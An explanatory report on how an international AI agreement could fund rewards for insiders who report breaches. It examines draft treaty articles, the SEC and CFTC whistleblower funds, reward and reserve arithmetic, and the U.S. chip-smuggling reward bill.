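# How to fund rewards for people who report breaches of an international AI agreement

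## Why an AI agreement may have no money for rewards

An international agreement on AI would commit states to limits on how they and their companies develop advanced AI systems, much as arms-control treaties limit missiles or chemical weapons. Each state would want to know whether the others were complying. Satellites, sales records and inspections could provide some of the evidence, but some could come only from people with inside knowledge, such as an engineer on a secret project or an electrician who wired an undeclared data centre. A reward, sometimes called a bounty, is money that an authority promises to a person whose information reveals a breach of the agreement.

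Insiders matter most where other ways of finding violations fail. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and concludes that the search for hidden computing capacity is the part of enforcement that fails first as violations come to need less computing power. Satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, but may miss smaller ones. Small sites also employ fewer people, so there are fewer potential informants and more reason to give each of them a motive to speak.

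National programmes usually pay informants a share of the violator's fine. Under a treaty there may be no fine to share, because the treaty body, the international organisation that runs the agreement from day to day, may have no power to fine anyone. Fines on companies then depend on an implementing law, a national law that makes breaches of the treaty punishable inside one country. A government that breaks the agreement itself is unlikely to enforce such a law against its own laboratory.

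### How the fullest draft agreement treats violators

The gap is easiest to see in the fullest draft agreement so far, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which includes a commentary on each article. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to threaten human survival. They offer the text as an example for negotiators, and no government has adopted it. Under the draft, member states would ban any training run (the computation that produces an AI model) above 10^24 arithmetic operations and supervise runs above 10^22. They would keep every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips in a declared and monitored site. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes cheating harder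 to detect.

Two organs would run the agreement. The Executive Council, which at first consists of only the United States and China, sets policy, adopts the budget and decides by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body, which is the treaty body in the sense above, tracks chips, coordinates checks on how their owners use them, and receives reports from states and individuals. Either Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions.

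Member states are responsible for punishing firms and researchers. Article IX requires each state to create or empower a national agency that penalises people and organisations for banned research, and to pass whatever statutes the agency needs. The commentary cites the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 as a precedent, so states could well impose fines under the agreement. Article IX covers only research, however. Articles IV and V require each state to prevent oversized training runs and hidden chips, but do not specify penalties. No clause directs the proceeds of a fine to the treaty body or to the person whose tip led to it, so the money would stay with the state that collected it unless that state's own law provided otherwise.

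Accusations against a state follow a different route, in Article XI. A government that suspects another notifies it, and the accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If doubts remain, the Council takes up the matter and can order a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site that the host must admit within 24 hours. Once the Council finds a breach, it has four listed responses:

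- more monitoring of the state's AI activities, or tighter restrictions on them;
- the surrender of AI hardware;
- a call for sanctions;
- a recommendation that member states take "Protective Actions", which under Article XII range from cyber sabotage and the seizure of chips to military strikes, normally as a last resort.

None of these four responses is a fine. The responses "may include" these four, so the Council could perhaps add a fine, but only by consensus, and neither the United States nor China is likely to vote to fine itself. The consensus rule also makes a reward harder to design. Challenge inspections need the consent of every Council member, and a formal finding of breach appears to need it too. If a reward depends on an official finding, a Council member accused of cheating could block the finding and therefore the reward.

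Of the four responses, only the surrender of hardware involves something with resale value. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025. At that price, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would be worth about $310 million. This figure is an illustration, not an estimate of what a fund could raise, because AI chips last only a few years and the draft has no rule on who would own the surrendered hardware or whether anyone could sell it.

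Other proposals would not produce fines or other money to reward informants either. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, found two expectations in the literature about how an agreement would be enforced. One is that violations would lead to sanctions or referral to the United Nations Security Council, as under most treaties. The other is that member states would hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and could switch it off. Finke assumes the first, weaker arrangement and concludes that a great power would keep its word mainly to protect its reputation.

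### Incentives without a payer

If fines cannot fund rewards, the treaty body's own budget might. Under Article III of the draft, that budget comes from assessed contributions, the yearly sums that states owe an international organisation under an agreed scale. Only members of the Executive Council owe them, so at the start the United States and China would be the only payers. They would also set the scale between them and approve the spending by consensus, so either could block funding for rewards. Funding rewards this way would therefore require the two states with the largest AI industries to volunteer money for information about their own breaches.

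In Article X of their draft agreement, Scher and colleagues promise informants "protections, incentives, and assistance", but no clause provides for a payment, an amount or a payer. The clauses that follow give details only of the protections and assistance. Member states must prevent retaliation, including dismissal, prosecution and violence, and must treat non-disclosure agreements as void where they would block a report. The Technical Body keeps confidential channels and allows anonymous reports. States offer asylum to informants and their families and arrange safe transit. The protections cover researchers, public officials, suppliers and contractors.

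The draft mentions paying informants only in its commentary. The notes to Article IX mention that states could offer them financial incentives. The notes to Article X repeat the idea as a possible modification but warn that people may see it as paying citizens to defect on their own countries. Both passages leave payment to individual states and give the treaty body no role. An appendix does allow other spending, since governments may buy chips from owners who come forward or subsidise their electricity. For informants, the appendix suggests that leaders present reporting as a patriotic or humanitarian duty.

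Scher and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that states would sign so strict an agreement only amid widespread fear of AI, and that some insiders would then come forward out of conviction. Beri and Baker (2026) offer some support in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*. Among 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020, they found an apparent moral motive in at least 87% of cases and a financial one in 27%. However, rewards were rarely on offer in those cases, so the 27% may understate how much money can motivate people. The sample also leaves out everyone who stayed silent, the people rewards are meant to persuade. More than half of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and disclosure damaged the careers of at least 43%. Conviction may be enough for some insiders, but relying on it would be risky for a treaty in which one undetected breach could matter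 so much.

Research on verification is more favourable to rewards but also does not address who would pay for them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks on large-scale AI computing. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work. The technical layers still need years of development or large-scale installation, while a whistleblower programme could start almost at once. Its weakness is that a violator may involve only a small, loyal and closely watched group in the breach.

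Baker and colleagues list financial rewards as one incentive for reporting, along with anonymity, training, a workplace culture that favours reporting, and asylum. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets and pays informants 10 to 30% of the fines that their tips helped to bring about. By their account, the SEC awarded about $600 million in 2023. That is an observed figure, but it comes from an agency that can fine companies and collect the money. Baker and colleagues recognise that rewards could tempt employees to invent accusations, so they propose paying only when someone can confirm the allegation independently. This condition is demanding for a treaty, since confirmation may require access that the accused state controls. They also doubt whether any of these incentives would work against a state that made a serious effort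 to divide up knowledge and secure loyalty. In their appendix on whistleblower programmes, they do not say who would pay the rewards, although elsewhere they suggest government institutes and philanthropists as funders of research on verification.

Proposals from 2026 still offer only one rule for funding rewards, a percentage of the fine. Beri and Baker recommend that AI whistleblowers receive a share of the sanction collected, again 10 to 30%. They also suggest that an international whistleblower programme could deter states from cheating, but a share of the sanction can fund rewards for reporting a state only if somebody can collect a sanction from that state. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals finds whistleblower protections in five and has no category for rewards. This is weak evidence of neglect, because the comparison merges related measures (it counts the work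 of Baker and colleagues, which does discuss rewards, under protections) and sets institutional design aside.

### Three kinds of violator

Whether that percentage is worth anything depends on who broke the agreement.

Rewards are easiest to fund when the violator is a private firm in a member state, because the firm has assets and is subject to courts and a national agency that can punish it. If the implementing law includes fines and reserves a share for informants, the violator's money can fund the reward, as in national programmes. The draft by Scher and colleagues leaves it to each state whether to include these provisions, so an informant in one country might earn a large sum while an informant in another gets nothing for the same information.

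Fines provide no money for rewards when the violator is a member government or a laboratory that it runs. The agency that should impose the penalty belongs to the state that committed the breach, and a fine would only move money from one public account to another. The Council's four responses put pressure on the state but raise no money. Such cases are not unusual. In Beri and Baker's sample, 43% of the organisations at fault were in the government sector, although a sample of famous and mostly American cases cannot show how common they would be under an AI treaty. Fines also provide no money when a firm breaks the rules with its government's quiet approval, because nobody applies the law that could fine it.

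Informants would also be most useful in this case, where fines are least able to fund rewards. In their appendix on the search for hidden chips, Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes as only somewhat useful to a state looking for undeclared clusters on its own territory, but very useful to other states checking on that state, at every size of cluster the agreement covers, down to 16 chips. Even a tightly compartmentalised state project needs many people, and foreign inspectors have few other ways to learn what those people know.

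The implementing laws don't cover an actor in a non-member state unless it keeps money or does business in a member state. Members can refuse to sell it chips, restrict its assets or, in extreme cases, take Protective Actions against it. Freezing assets stops the owner from using the money but doesn't transfer it to anyone else. Article X defines protected informants broadly enough to include someone who reports a dangerous project in a non-member country, and that person could ask for asylum. Money for a reward would have to come from the member states or another outside source.

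### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No agreement with a fund for such rewards is in force, and current talks are at a much earlier stage than the draft by Scher and colleagues. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. According to the Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), it would have four guardrails: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage those risks, and the public can be confident that AI serves good ends. The announcement contains no penalties, rewards or fund. Burnham wants a deal in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies, but the terms have not yet been agreed. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026)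 points out that the effort needs the United States and China to take part. The draft by Scher and colleagues also requires the consent and money of both states.

In the United States the nearest equivalent is a voluntary pledge. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. The companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by an independent board committee. The accord sets no penalties and leaves legislation for later. The British government also plans to legislate later, seeking international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).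 If other states do the same, an agreement could take effect before the national laws needed to collect fines under it, and there would be no money from violators to reward the first informants.

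## Working out how much money the rewards need

If fines cannot cover the first rewards, someone has to set money aside for them. The sum depends on how large each reward must be and how often the treaty body expects to pay one. No treaty has a record of either, so a designer has to start from illustrative figures and check them against American programmes and studies of whistleblowers in other fields.

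### A percentage or a fixed schedule

The SEC pays 10 to 30% of the fine, in total, to all the informants in a case. This needs no outside money, and bigger fines bring bigger rewards. It also prevents one kind of fraud. Beri and Baker point out that if a reward were larger than the fine, an employee and an employer could plan a breach together, pay the fine out of the reward and share the rest.

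The weakness of paying informants a percentage of the money collected is that they get nothing if none is collected. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) describes an informant who identified key witnesses, helped staff prepare subpoenas and saved them a good deal of time. The informant was paid nothing because the agency had collected no money by the time of its final order. Someone who reported a government would usually go unpaid for the same reason.

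The alternative is a fixed schedule, a published list of rewards that rise with the seriousness of the breach. Reporting an undeclared cluster slightly over the limit might earn a small reward, and reporting a secret training run above the ban threshold might earn a large one. The treaty body can pay these rewards even when nobody has collected a fine, and informants know the amount before they take any risk. But the money has to come from a source other than fines, and a schedule doesn't by itself protect against staged breaches. If reporting any hidden cluster earned $20 million, two people could spend little more than $500,000 on slightly more chips than the agreement allows, hide them, have one of them report the cluster and split the reward. The schedule therefore has to offer little for breaches that are cheap to stage and keep the largest rewards for those too expensive to stage for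 the money.

An agreement could use both methods. An informant who reported a firm would get the scheduled sum or a percentage of the collected fine, whichever was larger, and one who reported a government would get the scheduled sum. If the scheduled sum were $20 million, a 30% share would be larger once the collected fine passed about $67 million, and a 10% share would be larger once it passed $200 million. Beri and Baker would set the percentage higher than the SEC does unless the fines are very large, because AI staff may be giving up lucrative careers.

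The sums in the schedule should reflect both the seriousness of the breach and the informant's losses. Seriousness determines what the information is worth to the treaty body, while the informant's losses depend on her job and her country. The economist Yehonatan Givati, whose model Beri and Baker cite, finds that the best reward rises with both the violator's expected gain and what the informant stands to lose. The violator's gain sets a rough ceiling on what the treaty body should pay, and the informant's losses set a floor below which few people would report.

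### The smallest reward that leaves an informant no worse off

Simple arithmetic gives the floor. Suppose an engineer knows of a breach. Let L be the money she loses if her career ends, q the chance of that loss if she reports, and p the chance that the fund pays her the reward R. Reporting costs her qL on average and brings her pR. She comes out even when the two are equal, so the smallest sufficient reward is

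R = qL/p

Suppose L is $10 million, q is 0.5 and p is 0.25. Her expected loss is $5 million. The reward must be four times that, or $20 million, because she has only a one in four chance of receiving it. The SEC made an award of nearly that size in June 2026, according to WFTV's *Whistleblower's tip leads to $20M SEC award in Florida case* (2026), though the average award in fiscal 2026 was only about $2.4 million.

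If p doubles to 0.5, the necessary reward halves to $10 million. The average cost per informant stays at $5 million, because the fund pays half as much twice as often. At the break-even point this cost, pR, equals qL, so it doesn't depend on p. Halving q also halves the necessary reward, but it halves the average cost too. Protection that keeps informants in work therefore saves the fund money by lowering qL.

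If p is very low, rewards would have to be unrealistically large to work. The formula gives $500 million at p = 0.01, and no sum is large enough at p = 0. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, someone who reports a member of the Executive Council would face this problem if payment depends on a finding that the accused member can block. Payment should instead depend on technical staff confirming the facts.

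The formula also assumes that the loss is equally likely whether or not the report succeeds. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026), a formal model of reporting in Britain's health service, instead assumes that informants always bear some personal burden but are punished only if the authority declines their report. If the same $5 million loss fell only on informants whose reports failed, the break-even reward would be $15 million at p = 0.25 and $5 million at p = 0.5. Reliable checking would then matter even more than the simple formula implies. But a government is unlikely to spare an informant because she was right, so the simpler formula is safer for planning.

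### Checking the loss against AI salaries

For staff at a leading AI company, $10 million is a reasonable loss to assume. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports that the company spends an average of $106,920 per employee per month on compensation, so $10 million is just under eight years' pay. OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026), so $10 million is less than seven years of those awards.

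Those averages cover whole companies, and the best-known researchers have far more to lose. Beri and Baker cite a claim by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that Meta had offered several of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. With L at $100 million and the other values unchanged, the formula gives a reward of $200 million. A treaty fund could hardly pay that, so it would have to rely on these researchers' consciences or on reports from colleagues with less to lose. To take another illustrative figure, an electrician who stood to lose $1 million would need a reward of only $2 million.

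Current salaries may also be a poor guide to pay under an agreement. A ban on frontier research would eliminate many of today's highly paid jobs and reduce what an informant could earn lawfully, but a secret project might pay extra for silence. The treaty body would need to review L every few years, separately for company staff and for employees of state laboratories.

### Checking the two probabilities

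The value of 0.5 for q comes from Beri and Baker's 30 cases. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an American organisation that works with whistleblowers, and filled in 58 fields on each from interviews, press reports and academic work. Where the record was unclear, they gave a range, counting every unclear case as a no for the lower figure and as a yes for the upper. They found that 57 to 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation and 43 to 57% suffered harm to their careers. Disclosure had little or no effect on the careers of 23 to 40% and helped the careers of 17 to 30%.

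A career can be harmed without ending, and only 20 to 30% of the sample lost their jobs unjustly. Basing q on that narrower measure would set it at 0.25 and halve the reward to $10 million. There are reasons to keep the higher value, though. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as tight-knit, which could make it hard for a known informant to find another job, and governments can punish people more harshly than companies can.

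The sample leans towards famous American cases, includes only people whose reports eventually succeeded, and is small. Even if the lists fairly represented all whistleblowers, a sample of 30 would leave a margin of about 18 percentage points on either side of 50%, which alone would put the reward anywhere from $13 million to $27 million. Fame probably biases q as well, because only 13% of the sample sought anonymity, and an informant whom nobody can identify is harder to punish. Beri and Baker reply that some of their patterns match broader studies, but the matches they give concern people's motives and whom they chose to tell, not damage to careers.

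Evidence on p is no firmer. In fiscal 2025 the SEC granted awards to 48 people and refused 275, a success rate of about 15%. *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* gives a similar figure and puts the rate for 2024 at 34.5%. The agency then refused all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, according to *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. But Smoak (2026) reports in *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* that it had made 65 awards by the end of that year. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American derivatives markets, granted 15 applications in fiscal 2024 and denied 274, a rate of about 5% (CFTC, 2024).

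These rates measure something slightly different from p, because they cover people who claimed an award after the agency had won its case, including many whose tips played no part in it. An insider with good evidence should do better at that stage, but her payment also depends on the investigation succeeding. The assumed value of 0.25 lies between the SEC's rates for 2024 and 2025. Putting those two rates into the formula gives rewards of about $14 million and $33 million. When the odds change that much from year to year, a potential informant has little basis for a decision, so a treaty fund has good reason to publish clear conditions for payment.

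### What the formula leaves out

People also report for reasons other than money. Moral motives were common in Beri and Baker's sample, and at least a third of the whistleblowers seemed to hold a grudge. Such motives lower the reward a person needs. If exposing the breach were worth $2 million to the engineer in the example, her net loss would fall to $3 million and the break-even reward to $12 million. But money might also weaken these motives by making disclosure look like a sale. Beri and Baker cite a literature review that found conflicting experimental results on this point, and they conclude that the benefits of rewards probably outweigh the drawbacks.

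Attitudes to risk, however, can raise the reward needed. If payment and career loss are independent, the engineer has a 37.5% chance of losing her career and receiving nothing. *Snitches Get Stitches and End Up in Ditches*, a systematic review of research on people's willingness to report, lists ten studies in which money made people more willing, two of which found that larger rewards worked better. It also describes a study in which financial losses discouraged people more than gains encouraged them. If an informant gave losses twice the weight of gains, the $20 million reward would have to be $40 million. The factor of two is illustrative, and stated intentions are weak evidence of what people would do when their own jobs were at risk. Delay also raises the amount needed, because a reward paid years after a dismissal is worth less than the same sum today.

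It makes no sense to put a price on some losses. Four of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers (13%) received death threats, and three of the four worked for private companies. Conditions can be worse in low- and middle-income countries. *Whistleblowing as an anti-corruption strategy in health and pharmaceutical organizations*, a review of work on those countries, found accounts of informants who were treated as traitors or falsely accused of crimes, and some who were physically harmed or died. If an engineer on a secret state project escapes abroad but her parents or children cannot, the government can punish them in her place. Raising R does little to protect them. The treaty body would have to move the family out before inspectors acted on the information, and pay for this separately from the reward.

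### How large a reserve to hold

At the standard reward of $20 million for a serious breach, paying one reward every two years would have an expected cost of $10 million a year, or $50 million over five years. The frequency of payment is an assumption that no data support.

A fund that held exactly $50 million would often run short, because rewards do not arrive at even intervals. If reports are independent and their average rate is constant, the number of rewards in five years follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2.5. The probability of exactly k rewards is then

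P(k) = e^(−2.5) × 2.5^k / k!

Adding up these probabilities shows how likely a given reserve is to last five years without new money.

| Reserve | Rewards it can pay | Chance that it lasts five years |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 2 | 54% |
| $60 million | 3 | 76% |
| $80 million | 4 | 89% |
| $100 million | 5 | 96% |
| $120 million | 6 | 98.6% |
| $140 million | 7 | 99.6% |

A reserve of $100 million looks like a reasonable compromise. Adding another $40 million would cut the risk of a shortfall from about 4% to under 1%, but in most five-year periods the extra money would go unused. The risk depends heavily on how often the fund pays rewards. If it paid one a year instead of the assumed one every two years, the chance that $100 million would last five years would fall to 62%.

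The assumption that claims are independent is also doubtful, because one discovery can bring many claims. In one fraud case in fiscal 2024, the CFTC rewarded four informants. People who fear retaliation also have reason to come forward together. *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device* (2026) models a group whose members go public only once enough of them have signed up, because punishing many people is harder and more visible than punishing one. A political crisis or a defector's testimony could also set off reports about several sites in the same month.

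If the fund paid two claimants $20 million each for every breach, and breaches occurred half as often, its average cost would stay the same, but the chance that $100 million lasts five years would fall from 96% to 87%. The fund would need $120 million to get back to 96%.

The simplest protection is to pay one reward per breach and divide it among the informers, as the SEC does with its percentage award. *Argus* (2021), a design for bounties on pirated content, sets two conditions that a treaty fund could adopt. The total reward must not grow with the number of informers, so that nobody gains by reporting under several names, and an earlier informer must never receive less than a later one.

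Sharing a reward can push each person's portion below the break-even point. Four colleagues who split $20 million equally would get $5 million each. With L and p unchanged, that is enough only if acting together lowers each person's risk of losing a career from 50% to 12.5%. Paying a larger total to groups who report jointly might solve this, but it would bring back the incentive to invent extra claimants. A fixed maximum per breach, perhaps $30 million, would limit that incentive.

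### Running costs and idle money

Receiving and checking tips also costs money. The CFTC spent about $3.6 million administering its whistleblower programme in fiscal 2024, or roughly $2,100 for each of the 1,744 tips it received. A treaty body that spent the same total on administration would need an average of $13.6 million a year, including rewards. It would probably need more, because its staff would have to interview people in several languages, protect them from foreign intelligence services and judge technical evidence about chips and training runs.

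The number of tips is hard to predict. Two people sent about 12,000 of the roughly 27,000 tips that the SEC received in fiscal 2025. Critics cited by Beri and Baker consider the SEC's team of 30 to 50 people for sifting tips far too small. A government that wanted to hide a breach could flood the treaty body's channel with false reports, so the office would need quick ways to discard them.

Running costs continue in years without a reward, and a run of large rewards should not stop the work. The CFTC pays both awards and office expenses from one fund. Congress set up a separate account to cover expenses other than awards when the fund's free balance ran short. The CFTC Office of Inspector General (2026) lists the expiry of that account among the agency's top challenges for fiscal 2026. A treaty fund could avoid this problem by keeping its running costs in a separate budget from the start.

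The reserve also raises the opposite problem, because the money may go unspent if the fund deters breaches. Even at the assumed rate, there is an 8% chance of paying no reward in five years, and if fear of exposure halved the number of breaches, that chance would rise to 29%. Finance ministries would then see $100 million unused. The CFTC's fund held $212.7 million in September 2025, after a year in which its awards fell significantly, according to *CFTC Whistleblower Awards See Significant Decline in FY2025*.

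An idle reserve of $100 million would earn $4 million a year at 4% interest, slightly more than the CFTC's office cost in 2024. A harder problem is interpreting a lack of claims, which could mean either that states are complying or that informants are too frightened to speak. Member states would need other evidence to tell which, such as the number of credible tips, how long staff take to check them, and surveys of whether AI workers know about the reward and believe the fund would pay it.

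## How national programmes pay rewards from fines

The SEC and the CFTC deal with uneven awards by pooling fines. Each agency pays informants from a fund made up of fines and other payments from past violators, so an informant's reward may come from a case unrelated to hers. Congress created both funds in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which reformed American financial regulation. They are the best working examples of a violator-funded pool.

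### From tip to award at the SEC

Suppose an accountant tells the SEC that her employer has misled investors. She can give her name or report anonymously through a lawyer. If the SEC wins or settles the case, a court or the agency orders the company to pay. She can claim an award only if the order is for more than $1 million.

An informant's award is a percentage of the fine that the company actually pays. If the SEC obtained an order for $100 million and the company went bankrupt after paying $30 million, the award would be between $3 million and $9 million. The SEC publishes a notice of each case that qualifies, and informants then have 90 days to apply. Staff recommend whether to pay and how much, applicants can contest the recommendation, and the agency makes the final decision.

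Meanwhile, the SEC returns as much of the company's money as it can to the investors who lost money. The rest goes into the Investor Protection Fund, or to the Treasury if the fund already holds more than $300 million when the money arrives.

The SEC bases the award on everything it collected, including money it returned to investors. If a company paid $100 million and investors received $90 million of it, a 20% award would come to $20 million, twice what was left. The fund covers the difference with fines from other cases, many of which began without any informant. A court that pays the informant directly from the fine, as American courts can in ship pollution cases, can't draw on fines from other cases.

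The fund stops taking in fines once its balance is above $300 million, but a single fine can carry it past that figure. If the fund held $290 million and a fine of $200 million arrived, the whole $200 million could go in. The fund would then take no more fines until awards had brought it back down to $300 million. If it held too little for an award, the SEC would have to make up the shortfall from the money it collected in that informant's case. The SEC pays the staff who handle tips from its ordinary budget, not from the fund.

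Total awards vary widely from year to year. The SEC's total fell from about $600 million in fiscal 2023 to about $255 million in 2024 and about $60 million in 2025, then rose to roughly $156 million in 2026. One informant received $279 million of the 2023 total, the largest award the agency has ever made. That payment would have left a fund of $300 million with $21 million. The SEC can recover from such a payment because it brings several hundred cases a year and soon collects new fines, but a treaty body might wait years for its next fine.

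### The award that nearly emptied the CFTC's fund

The CFTC's fund follows the same pattern, but its trigger is only $100 million. The fund pays for the whistleblower office and for programmes that teach customers to recognise fraud. In 2021 the agency expected to make an award so large that it could use up the fund. Committing that money to the informant would have left nothing for the salaries of the staff who handled other tips.

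The award came in October 2021 and was worth nearly $200 million. Press reports linked it to Deutsche Bank's manipulation of benchmark interest rates, a case the bank had settled in 2015. A gap of several years between fine and award is a problem for a fund whose deposits depend only on its balance when a fine arrives. If the fund holds $101 million that day, even a $1 billion fine goes to the Treasury, although it may lead to a $300 million award later.

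The CFTC's fund also owed the informant a percentage of fines that other authorities had collected and kept. By the CFTC's account, the informant had helped in its own case and in two related ones, brought by another American regulator and a foreign regulator. Under American law, the size of an award also depends on the money collected in related cases. An AI agreement could easily produce the same problem, since one smuggling network might break the implementing laws of several states.

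In July 2021, before the CFTC announced the award, Congress passed the CFTC Fund Management Act. The Act let the agency move up to $10 million from the fund into a separate account for the costs of the two offices, so that a single large award could not use up the money for their staff. But Congress left the trigger at $100 million and made the account temporary, and the account's expiry has made funding the offices a problem again.

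A fund that is large enough for an ordinary year can be emptied by one exceptional case. At the maximum share of 30%, a case that brought in $333 million would produce an award of $100 million, equal to the CFTC's entire trigger balance. A $1 billion case would do the same to the SEC's fund. A treaty body could limit this risk by capping the reward for each breach, as with the illustrative maximum of $30 million, or by setting aside 30% of every large fine when it arrived and holding the money until informants had made their claims. The cap makes the reserve easier to calculate, but it may be too low for a senior researcher who would give up $100 million by speaking.

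### A reward fund for reports of AI chip smuggling

The closest equivalent for AI is the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, a bill in the U.S. Senate. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces U.S. restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips, and the bill would require it to set up a reward programme for people who report violations. The programme would cover all goods under export control, but the bill's stated concern is the diversion of leading AI chips to adversaries of the United States. Enforcing an AI agreement that limited computing power would require much the same information.

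Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing our Chips Act in April 2025. Its reward programme would follow the SEC's and need no new money from Congress, according to Warner's office in *Warner, Rounds Introduce Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American AI Chips* (2025). Both foreigners and Americans could claim awards. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 20 May 2026, according to Rocco's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, written for an advocacy group that had endorsed the bill.

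Under the bill the U.S. Senate passed, an informant could receive 10 to 30% of the collected fine. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report was credible and, if so, open an investigation. The bill has no minimum fine, so a fine of $200,000 could bring an award of $20,000 to $60,000.

The awards would come from a new Export Compliance Accountability Fund at the Treasury. BIS could deposit only fines from cases that began because of an informant's original information or depended on it. This source is much narrower than the SEC's, but it should normally cover the awards, because the whole fine goes into the fund and the informant gets at most 30% of it. The exception is fines that go by law to funds for victims of crime or of state-sponsored terrorism. The bill keeps that money out of the new fund but doesn't clearly exclude it from the sum that determines the award.

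BIS would pay the start-up costs from its own budget until the fund received its first deposits. Congress would therefore appropriate no extra money, but BIS would have less to spend on its other work in the meantime. BIS would permanently pay for the programme's publicity from its own budget.

At the end of each fiscal year, the fund would have to give its surplus to the Treasury, keeping only what BIS estimated it would need for outstanding awards. Suppose the first successful case brought in $50 million, and BIS paid $10 million to the informant and spent $4 million running the programme. The remaining $36 million would go to the Treasury at the end of the year. If no informant's case produced a fine in the following year, the fund would be empty. The clause on start-up costs would no longer apply, because the fund would already have received deposits. BIS could presumably use its general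 budget, but the bill does not guarantee this.

This rule can work for an agency that pays an informant only after collecting a fine from the violator. It would not work for a treaty body that wanted to reward someone for exposing a government laboratory, because the body would have to pay the reward from earlier surpluses, which this rule requires it to give up every year.

The bill is also unclear about seized goods. It lists forfeiture of property among the results the programme should reward, but its clauses on eligibility, award size and deposits mention only fines. Someone whose tip led BIS to a warehouse of smuggled chips might get nothing if the smuggler could not pay a fine. An implementing law for an AI agreement should therefore state whether informants get a share of the proceeds when the authority sells seized hardware.

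### How the House and Senate versions differ

Tom Kean and Julie Johnson introduced the U.S. House version of the *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* in late 2025. It would create a lasting reserve of $100 million, adjusted for inflation, or enough to cover all pending awards, whichever was greater. Informants would qualify only if the fine exceeded $1 million, the same threshold the SEC uses. Above that threshold BIS "shall" pay, whereas in the Senate's text it "may" pay, so informants in large cases would be more certain of an award under the House version.

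It also has two weaknesses. It has no clause on start-up costs, and it allows awards for related cases that other American agencies bring, although only BIS's own fines go into the fund. The same mismatch hurt the CFTC, but BIS has discretion over these awards and the reserve would help to cover them.

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025), as Rounds and Warner first introduced it, had a worse flaw. It would have sent the fund's entire year-end balance to the Treasury, with no exception for awards not yet paid. BIS could have collected a fine in August, lost the money at the end of September and had nothing left to pay the informant in October.

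| Fund | Fines that go in | What the fund can keep | Who pays the running costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC | Any fine not returned to victims, unless the balance is above $300 million | The whole balance | The SEC's ordinary budget |
| CFTC | Any fine not returned to victims, unless the balance is above $100 million | The whole balance | The fund, with a temporary separate account from 2021 |
| Chip bill, Senate text of 2025 | Fines from informants' cases | Nothing after the year's expenses | BIS at first, then the fund |
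| Chip bill, Senate text of May 2026 | Fines from informants' cases | Estimated outstanding awards | BIS at first, then the fund |
| Chip bill, House text | Fines from informants' cases | $100 million or all pending awards, whichever is greater | The fund, with no start-up clause |

The House has moved more slowly than the Senate. Its Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version of the bill by 43 votes to 1 on 22 April 2026, according to FastDemocracy's tracking page, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*. Two months later, wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* still listed that vote as the latest action.

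In June, Kean also offered the measure as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress often uses to pass smaller proposals. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept both the $1 million threshold and the $100 million reserve. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, named three other chip bills that senior senators planned to include in the Senate's defence bill, but not the reward programme. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House had passed its defence bill by mid-October, but the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee. The two chambers would have to agree on one text before any reserve could exist.

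### How much fines vary from year to year

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank that supports the bill, reports in its *Issue Brief* that the annual total of export penalties since fiscal 2011 has ranged from $2.4 million to over $1 billion, with a median of $29 million.

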